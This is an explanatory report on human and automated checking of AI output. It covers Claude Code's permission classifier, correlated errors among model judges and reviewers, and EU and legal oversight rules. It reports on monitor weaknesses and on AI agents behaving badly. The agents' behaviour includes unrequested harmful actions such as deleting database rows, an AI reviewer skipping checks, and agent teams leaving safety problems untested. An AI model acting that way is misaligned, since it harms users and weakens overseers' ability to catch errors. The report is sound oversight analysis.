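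Senders's rule doesn't include the effort of looking or the harm from a missed signal. A model by Jaime Carbonell, which Eisma and colleagues also describe, includes the harm. While a pilot reads one instrument, she risks missing a problem on any of the others. The risk for each instrument is the harm from a missed problem times the chance that there is one, which grows with the time since she last looked. She should look next at the instrument with the highest risk.

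Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied human supervisors of machines, asked how long a supervisor should wait if each look has a cost and what she learned last time gradually goes out of date. A simplified version applies to someone supervising an AI agent. Suppose a look takes k minutes, the agent goes off course once every m minutes on average, and each minute it then spends off course wastes d minutes of her time. If she looks every T minutes and always notices a problem, it will have lasted T/2 minutes on average. Her average loss per minute is approximately:

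k/T + d·T/(2m)

The loss is lowest when:

T = √(2·k·m/d)

If a supervisor takes two minutes to check on an agent, the agent goes off course every 20 hours on average, and each minute off course wastes one minute, she should check about every 69 minutes. When something goes wrong, she will find out about 35 minutes late on average, although she is supervising as well as she can. If the agent goes off course four times as often, she should check only twice as often.

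In this model, looking too rarely loses her little time unless she is far from the best interval. At the best interval, 69 minutes, looks and wasted work together take about 3.5 minutes an hour. If she waits twice as long or half as long, they take about 4.3 minutes.

People sometimes check more often than they should. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, participants predicted a randomly changing signal, and each look counted against their score, as did the size of their errors. They tended to avoid long intervals between looks even where the best plan included them.

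### A reanalysis of the flight simulation

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson brought together the two sides of the dispute. They modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, assigned a penalty to departures from it, and then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment.

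In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best monitoring plan was the same however reliable the automation was. People whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than the others, which supports Parasuraman. But they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency, which should get worse as people come to trust the system.

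The improvement isn't decisive, because people may have got better at the simulation as a whole while complacency slowed their progress. The model's result about reliability also can't apply to every task, since a lower error rate does justify a shorter check of the analyst's briefs.

Moray and Inagaki are right on their main point, that an observer can't diagnose complacency from missed failures alone. Parasuraman's evidence shows that people can monitor well or badly depending on how the automation behaves, but identifying who monitors too little requires a model of the best monitoring plan.

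### What users of a coding agent do

Claude Code, a coding agent, provides the most detailed data on how much people supervise AI at work. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users reject 3% of the prompts that ask permission for an action, but 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes.

Many users also avoid the prompts altogether. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and almost all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

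Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people faced with repeated prompts stop paying close attention to them. That explanation is plausible, but a high approval rate is weak evidence for it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected all the dangerous commands and no others would approve 99.9%.

Whether it is worth reading a prompt carefully depends on how common dangerous commands are, how much time one would waste, and how often reading catches them. Suppose careful reading takes ten seconds and catches 80% of dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, careful reading saves time only if a dangerous command would waste more than about three and a half hours. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, the threshold is almost 350 hours. The threshold also rises if people catch fewer dangerous commands. At the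 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's paid testers, it would be about 20 hours for one dangerous command in 1,000.

Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. So approving by hand doesn't prevent all serious harm. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the figure doesn't show how often such harm occurs overall. Anthropic hasn't published the share of commands that are dangerous in ordinary use.

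The contrast with plans is more informative. Plans appear less often than permission prompts, and a mistake in a plan can spoil all the work that follows, so it makes sense to give plans more attention. But users may reject many plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so 39% isn't a rate of detected errors.

#### Experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among experienced users, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

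Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, and they step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' method would be a sensible way to save attention, since a user can often undo a mistake. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

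Not all interruptions are checks, though. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists the reasons for them. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to the same article. If these shares hold for them, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

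The comparison may also partly reflect who becomes an experienced user. People who dislike supervising an agent, or who find it unreliable, may stop using it before they reach hundreds of sessions. Those who remain may have trusted it more from the start. Manual approval is also the default in these data, so some users may just have taken a while to change it.

Evidence on whether people adjust their supervision to the risk is mixed. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. It makes sense to supervise a more reliable agent less, but a better agent would also need fewer interventions from someone who watched it just as closely.

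On the other hand, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. If complex tasks go wrong more often, people supervised least where supervision might have been most useful. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may be giving the agent more of the complex work. People who didn't approve each step could still have checked the result.

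Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have by default sent each action to an automated classifier instead of asking the user.

### What workers report

Surveys cover a wider range of work but reveal less about checking. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed US adults about ten common work tasks. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and largely reworked or redid 5%.

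Only 6% of the outputs went out entirely unchanged. Someone who makes a small edit has read at least part of the output, and someone who changes nothing may have read it all and found no errors, so we can't conclude that people failed to check two-thirds of the outputs. Epoch AI itself warns that the amount of editing isn't a direct measure of quality.

Other surveys cover checking itself, but their findings are mixed. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 employed US adults by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder. In the survey, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it. But only 52% said AI played some role in their work, so it is unclear whether the 35% is a share of all workers surveyed or only of those who use AI.

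Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* describes a British survey by the company UnlikelyAI that suggests much more checking. Respondents estimated that employees in their organisations spent two hours and 41 minutes a week using AI, and two hours and 30 minutes verifying or redoing its output. These are guesses, partly about other people's time. Spending almost as long on checking as on using AI isn't necessarily excessive, because at an error rate of 5%, the analyst's best plan is to spend six minutes on instructions and about nine on checking.

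None of these surveys measured how often the AI was wrong or what a mistake would cost. A worker who rarely checks suggestions for a team lunch and one who rarely checks dosage instructions could give the same answer.

### Does checking respond to costs and rewards?

If people decide sensibly how much to check, they should check more when checking is easier or mistakes have worse consequences. Experiments can test this by changing one of these factors at a time.

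In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations didn't make people less likely to accept wrong answers on easy mazes, but they did on hard mazes when they made an answer much quicker to verify. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn a larger bonus for being right. At least some of what looks like blind trust is therefore a response to the effort of checking and the reward for being right.

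Later work fits this account. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, fact-checkers spent less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as uncertain.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua got a more worrying result in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. He asked them to assess job applications and randomly gave each a better AI, a worse one or none. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse one.

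A checker who weighs time against benefit would put in less effort when the AI is better. The recruiters' lower accuracy is harder to justify, but it doesn't prove that they checked too little. If a check is useful only when someone completes it, a slightly better AI can make it rational to stop checking, even if accuracy falls as a result. Ruling this out would require estimating what the recruiters' time was worth and what their mistakes cost.

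#### Accountability

An employer can also make a missed error matter more to staff by holding them accountable for it. Le and Kunz (*When humans stop thinking*, 2026) tested this in six experiments with 1,370 participants. Each participant imagined being an employee and reviewed something an AI had written. Some read that they had to verify it thoroughly and that a manager would review it. In the first experiment, they also had to justify their decisions. Others read that they were responsible only for basic verification and that no manager would look at it.

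| Task | Error in the AI's output | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts for a clothes shop | Wrong opening hours and shipping terms | People who felt less accountable were more complacent, and complacent people were more likely to accept false posts |
| Customer feedback report, reviewed by 160 retail workers | Invented praise for colour options | Same pattern, and experience in retail made no clear difference to complacency |
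| Email for a car dealer | Online-only offer extended to the showroom | Same pattern, but accountability had no clear link with over-reliance on AI |
| Refund request | Missing charger left out | Accountability mattered most when the task was complex and the workload high |
| Clinic schedule | Doctor's break left out | Complacency reduced willingness to check only when the work depended on a team |
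| Warranty letter | Possible manufacturing defect ignored | Complacency made people more prone to accept errors if the firm judged them on procedure, but not if it judged them on results |

Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability is the main cause of complacency, but their results support a weaker claim. The statistical analysis seems to use people's ratings of how accountable they felt, and these ratings may differ for reasons other than the instructions people read. For example, a conscientious person might both feel more accountable and check more, whatever the instructions.

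The effect on accepted errors also appears only indirectly, through complacency. People who felt less accountable tended to be more complacent, and more complacent people tended to accept more wrong outputs. When the analysis controlled for complacency, accountability had no significant link with accepting wrong outputs in any of the first three experiments.

The indirect effect was small in the first experiment, where the instructions changed people's sense of accountability by 0.44 points. By Le and Kunz's estimates, this would raise the odds of accepting the post with the wrong opening hours by about 7%. In the car dealer experiment, where the instructions changed people's sense of accountability by 2.76 points, the odds of accepting the false email would rise by about 32%.

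Le and Kunz define complacency as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output, even when it contains errors. This definition has the problem Moray and Inagaki identified, because it doesn't say how much validation would be worthwhile. Participants in the low-accountability group read that they needed to do only basic verification, so if they checked less, they may just have been following instructions.

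An employee with several urgent tasks gives up more by spending a minute on checking, so she should check less. Checking less is harder to defend in a team, because if each person relies on someone else to check, nobody may do it, although they would all prefer that somebody did.

The warranty experiment has the clearest practical use. If an employer judges reviewers on whether they follow the procedure, reviewers can comply without finding any errors. Judging them on results gives them a reason to look for errors, at least if someone eventually discovers the ones they miss.

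### Telling economy from neglect

Since people respond to effort and reward, an employer who sees staff checking very little can't tell whether they are careless. Suppose three analysts, Ann, Beth and Carol, each spend about 0.8 minutes checking a brief, although the assistant errs in 10% of briefs and the firm would be best served by 12.3 minutes.

Ann believes the error rate is 1%. If it were, 0.8 minutes of checking would be the right amount, so her mistake is over-trust. People can easily make this kind of mistake, even about their own work. The software developers in METR's first trial, for example, overestimated how much time AI had saved them. Training may help. The Conversation's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that people with training use AI more critically and make fewer errors. But they may also differ from other people in other ways, and less than half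 of employees say they have received any training or guidance on AI.

Beth knows that the error rate is 10%, but she bears only about 69 of the 600 minutes that a missed error wastes. Her short check is therefore best for her but much too short for her employer. The same difference between workers' and employers' interests leads some workers to delegate tasks their employers would rather they did by hand.

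Carol knows the error rate and bears the full loss, but she checks for 0.8 minutes out of habit. Of the three, only Carol is complacent without also being misinformed or badly rewarded.

Their employer can find out which problem each has by changing one thing at a time. If he shows them the true error rate, Ann should start checking for about 12 minutes, while Beth and Carol don't change. If he then makes them bear the full loss, Beth should start checking for about 12 minutes too. If Carol still checks for 0.8 minutes, neither information nor incentives will help, and he needs to change how she works, such as by giving her fewer briefs at a time or a specific list of figures to trace.

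He can also test whether people adjust their checking by the right amount. With the analyst's figures, doubling either the error rate or the net loss from an escaped error should lengthen the best check by about 3.5 minutes. Someone who checks longer when the loss doubles but not when the error rate does probably hasn't noticed that the assistant has got worse.

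## Can another AI do the checking?

An automated reviewer is cheap enough for the analyst to use on every brief. Suppose a second model reviews each draft, and each review costs her firm as much as six seconds of her time. If the model catches 90% of errors, the break-even error rate is 0.1 / (0.9 × 590), or about one in 5,300, compared with about one in 24 for her own 24-minute check.

False alarms then become the main burden. If the reviewer also flags one sound brief in ten, and she needs five minutes to confirm that each is fine, the break-even rate rises to about one in 890. That is still low enough to make the review worthwhile for almost any assistant. But only about a third of the flags are real when the assistant errs in 5% of briefs, and only one in 12 when it errs in 1%. After dismissing that many false alarms, a person may well dismiss a real one too.

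### When both models make the same mistake

The reviewer's misses matter more, because they may coincide with the drafter's mistakes. Let p₁ be the share of briefs the drafter gets wrong, p₂ the share the reviewer misjudges, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

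share both get wrong = p₁·p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

They apply it to two models judging the same false claims, but it holds for any two yes-or-no errors. Suppose the drafter errs in 5% of briefs and the reviewer misjudges 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of briefs, so the reviewer catches 90% of the drafter's errors. The last column shows how long the analyst should check each brief that the reviewer passes, assuming the remaining errors are no harder for her to find than the ones the reviewer caught.

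| Correlation | Errors the reviewer catches | Briefs still wrong | Best human check (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 1.2% | 2.2 |
| 0.26 | 56% | 2.2% | 5.3 |
| 0.39 | 39% | 3.0% | 6.9 |

If the reviewer's errors were independent of the assistant's, she could stop checking the briefs that pass. At a correlation of 0.39, she should still check each one for 6.9 minutes, only two minutes less than with no reviewer. The reviewer is still worth running because it costs as much as six seconds of her time, and catching even 39% of errors saves about 11 minutes per brief if nobody else checks.

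The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. It is the average correlation between two models' errors. By a standard formula, nine such judges carry as much information as about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)), and adding more judges could never raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

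The answer key in that experiment was the majority view of 100 people, on questions where people often disagree. The correlation may be lower for a revenue figure that can be checked against a filing. Comparing two models' answers also still reveals a problem when the models are wrong in different ways. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

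Users often choose a reviewer from another developer to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the analyst would do better to measure a particular pair than to go by who developed the models. Switching to another type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tended to err on the same items.

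She can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both "revenue rose" and "revenue fell" must be wrong about at least one of them. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to show that at least 11% were. This method can't expose a model that consistently gives the wrong answer, and a model trained to be consistent will rarely contradict itself.

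### How Claude Code's automatic mode works

Claude Code's automatic mode uses a second model to review the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product decides what to do with an action in this order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It ignores rules so broad that they would allow almost any command.
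2. It approves most actions that only read files and most edits inside the user's working folder.
3. It sends everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except simple look-ups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't persuade it to make a bad decision or adopt the agent's faulty reasoning. But the classifier and the agent are normally both Claude models, so they may still miss the same mistakes.

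When Anthropic introduced the mode, the classifier worked in two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no and erred towards blocking. The second reasoned more carefully about the actions the first had flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. The first stage alone would catch about nine of them and raise 850 false alarms. Both stages together would catch about eight and raise only 40 false alarms. Anthropic accepted the extra misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

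The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real actions. The true rate could be from about 8% to 30%, and the sample includes only dangerous actions that someone noticed. Anthropic tested an older classifier model than the one named in the documentation, so the current rate may differ.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

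If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, automatic mode pauses and Anthropic's software goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, automatic mode resumes. In a run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't go ahead and the agent keeps working.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate 20 blocks. A hand-back therefore more likely means that the agent keeps trying something the classifier blocks, often because the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Only blocks trigger a hand-back, so the user gets no prompt when the classifier wrongly allows an action.

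A user who wants to decide on certain actions herself can write a rule that makes Claude Code always prompt her first. She can also tell the agent to wait for her review before it deploys anything. The classifier will enforce that instruction only while her message remains in the conversation, and Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long session, so a written rule is safer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

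### Reviewers that don't look

An AI reviewer can also miss errors because it decides not to check. In October 2026, Lijo ran 540 sessions to study AI drafting and review, and in most of them an AI reviewer checked financial briefs. Each brief gave nine figures: the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up the correct figures one at a time. It was told to count each look-up as three minutes and an escaped error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes divided by 600).

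In one part of the experiment, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. In 96% of these 120 reviews, the reviewer checked either all nine figures or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above, it always did. The reviewer had worked out the break-even rate and used it to choose between checking everything and checking nothing.

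A few look-ups per brief would sometimes have been better than checking everything or nothing. With a single look-up, the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors, because it was good at guessing which figure was wrong. At a 5% error rate, the average total would have been about 23 minutes with one look-up per brief, 27 with everything checked and 30 with nothing checked. In the model of optimal checking time, by contrast, effort rises gradually with the error rate.

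Lijo then told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% when it was really 30%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to errors that wasted 135 minutes per brief.

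Lijo told another group of reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this warning didn't solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and still checked nothing. But whenever a reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the brief. An operator can therefore avoid this failure by leaving the error rate out of the instructions and requiring a look-up for every figure.

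The experiment was small and used only one reviewer model. With 40 briefs in the misinformed group, the share with a wrong figure could plausibly be between 10% and 35%. The planted errors may also have been easier to find than natural ones. Lijo had hoped to compare the two, but the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

Review was a waste in this case because the drafts were already free of errors. Having Haiku write each brief and Sonnet review it cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write it alone and took 3.2 times as long, and the final briefs had no errors with either method.

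### Calibrating a judge with human checks

The analyst might also want an AI judge to estimate the error rate across thousands of briefs. She can't just count its flags, because some are false alarms and some errors go unflagged. But she can correct the count if she knows how the judge performs on sound and faulty briefs. Let a be the share of sound briefs it passes, b the share of faulty ones it passes, and r the share of all briefs it passes. Then:

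error rate = (a − r) / (a − b)

If the judge passes 95% of sound briefs, 40% of faulty ones and 92.25% overall, the error rate is (0.95 − 0.9225)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 5%, although the judge flagged 7.75%. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, this kind of correction improves the estimate but not the judge. The correction doesn't identify the faulty briefs.

To estimate a and b, she has to check some briefs herself. She could instead skip the judge and estimate the error rate from a random sample of her own checks. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare the number of human checks each route needs for the same precision. With q for the error rate, and assuming unlimited free AI judgments, the ratio is:

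checks without the judge / checks with it = q(1 − q)(a − b)² / [(1 − q)√(a(1 − a)) + q√(b(1 − b))]²

The judge saves human effort only if this is greater than one. Without a judge, the analyst needs 475 checks to estimate a 5% error rate with a standard error of one percentage point.

| Sound briefs the judge flags | Faulty briefs it catches | Human checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 1,770 |
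| 5% | 90% | 680 |
| 1% | 60% | 410 |
| 1% | 90% | 150 |

An AI judge that catches 90% of errors but also flags 5% of sound briefs would make checking harder. When most briefs are sound, even a small uncertainty about the false-alarm rate can represent more briefs than the few that contain real errors.

Even the saving in the last row is mostly theoretical. It requires about 21 of the 150 briefs to be faulty, and at a 5% error rate she would have to check more than 400 random briefs to find that many. Choi and colleagues leave this search out of their comparison. She could avoid it by planting errors, but that works only if the judge catches planted errors about as often as natural ones.

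Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge and a model on multiple-choice questions. The ratio was above one for only six pairings, and for none on a second test that included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have required about four times as many human checks. GPT-5.5 got 80.5% of the questions right, so a judge that passed every answer would have scored almost as well.

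Stronger judges would save more, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no correction can reduce the number of human checks by more than half. The analyst also has to recalibrate when she changes either model. Kim and colleagues found that judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company.

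### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Adding agents can reduce checking if each one attends only to its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

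With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only one to five points for the remaining two. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed it.

Across all five models, the average gap was 24 points. It shrank to four points after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing. This supports their explanation, *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent leaves a shared problem to the others. The adjustment can't prove it, though, and an AI model classified the agents' behaviour. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and these behaviours explained them consistently for only one model.

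Reviews within the team didn't reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. This held whether the programmers reviewed one another, each had a dedicated reviewer, or the manager reviewed everything. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

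All the agents were Claude models, so other developers' models might behave differently. Still, an analyst who splits a brief among several agents should have one of them check the finished brief against the filings. Otherwise, the agent that extracts the figures may leave errors for the agent that writes the brief to catch, and that agent may use the figures without checking them.

### Tests and proofs

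Checking software often takes almost no effort, because a program can do it. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes methods ranging from tests to mathematical proofs. A test runs the code on particular inputs. For a proof, someone first writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the code must do. A program called a verifier then confirms that the code meets the specification for every possible input.

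Formal verification makes the reviewer's detection rate almost irrelevant for errors that the specification covers. An AI can write both the code and the proof, and the user doesn't have to trust it, because an invalid proof won't pass. If each attempt takes a few seconds, the AI can keep trying until it succeeds without taking up anyone's attention.

But the verifier can't check whether the specification itself is right. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program that must return its output in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. In the part of the study that used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, every specification the researchers had labelled defective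 still passed verification.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) points out that a specification may certify a wrong program if it is too weak, or reject a correct one if it is too strict. The paper argues that as AI gets better at writing code and proofs, the hard part becomes turning an informal request into the right specification. One AI can draft the specification and another can compare it with the request, but both may misread the request in the same way.

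The analyst would face the same problem if she had software that compared every figure in a brief with the company's filing. The software would pass a brief about the wrong quarter if it also used the filing for that quarter, and it would pass a brief with no figures. She would still have to decide which figures the client needs, for which period, and what counts as a match.

That decision takes much less of her time per brief if she can reuse it. An hour spent on the requirements for 1,000 similar briefs adds under four seconds to each, whereas a one-off request needs its own requirements. But with reuse, a missing requirement can let the same kind of error into all 1,000 briefs while every automated check passes. She should therefore read some of the finished briefs as the client would, to see whether they answer the client's question.

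## What follows for oversight that relies on human verification?

Laws, professional rules and company policies often rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. To do this, the person must have enough time, look at the output, be able to recognise an error, and have the power to correct it or stop the system. If any of these is missing, errors get through much as if nobody were checking.

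A shortage of time can also undermine human verification. In an extension of their model, Huang and colleagues give the worker a limited budget of time or attention. If the budget is too tight for her to do the task by hand and she is also a weak checker, she delegates it without checking.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for review and each check takes 12 minutes, so it can check 200 outputs a week. If 3% of outputs contain an error and reviewers detect 60% of the errors in the outputs they check, they catch 3.6 errors a week. That number does not rise when there are more outputs to review.

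| Outputs per week | Share checked | Errors | Errors caught | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 50% | 12 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 30 | 3.6 | 26.4 |
| 4,000 | 5% | 120 | 3.6 | 116.4 |

At 4,000 outputs, better reviewers would hardly help. Even if they caught every error in the 200 outputs they checked, 114 errors in the unchecked outputs would escape. Checking all 4,000 would take 800 hours a week, and at a 60% detection rate 48 errors would still escape. To bring the number of escaped errors back down to 8.4 without more checking, the assistant's error rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.22%.

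Higher volume can easily outweigh a moderate improvement in accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. A team with fixed hours for checking does worse. If it goes from 400 outputs with a 3% error rate to 1,200 with a 1.5% error rate, its undetected errors rise from 8.4 to 16.2.

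It may still make sense for the team to produce more. Going from 400 outputs a week to 4,000 raises the share that go out with an error only from 2.1% to 2.9%. If an uncaught error wastes 600 minutes, an unchecked output wastes 18 minutes on average, and many outputs are worth more than that. But telling clients that people review the team's work would be misleading, because at 4,000 outputs a week its checks remove only 3% of the errors.

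### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on" a system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

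The Act is most specific about overseers' power to intervene. They must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to understand the system's limitations and interpret its output correctly. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Support could include time, but neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum detection rate.

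The weakest part of this kind of oversight is the assumption that people will check closely if they know about automation bias. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on using AI critically, yet planted errors still led many of them to wrong diagnoses. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it didn't prevent these mistakes.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a distance. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. If each catches 60% of false matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 84%. If they tend to miss the same ones, the second person adds much less. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the rule would be disproportionate.

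For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires oversight that matches the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. It doesn't explicitly require a person to check every output, so a well-designed spot-check could presumably be part of that oversight. But organisations would need evidence that the spot-check works. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough, though a chart can only show who is responsible for oversight, not how many errors that person catches.

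None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their developers change the design significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

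### Lawyers' duty to verify

Lawyers had a duty to check their filings long before AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. She can't transfer this duty to a chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them.

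Most of the assumptions hold for lawyers who draft filings with AI. A lawyer can usually decide how much AI-drafted work to take on, and she can delete any citation before she signs and expose an invented case by looking it up. Yet Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, so some lawyers evidently don't check. The count doesn't show how common this is, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI.

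Skipping this check also rarely makes sense. Suppose looking up a citation takes two minutes, and filing a fabricated one wastes 2,000 minutes on hearings, corrections and apologies. Looking up every citation then saves time on average if more than one in 1,000 is fabricated. Checking a filing with 20 citations takes 40 minutes.

The duty is much harder to meet when the assistant leaves out an important precedent or cites a real case that doesn't support the argument, which the lawyer can only discover by reading the case.

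Professional guidance allows spot-checking for some work. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, how much a lawyer should verify depends on the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read every contract. The size of that test matters, though, because ten accurate summaries would still be consistent with an error rate of about one in four.

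### AI research under human supervision

AI companies now delegate much of their own research to AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. When Claude leads, it does most of a task from a high-level request, while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can do all this without understanding the work.

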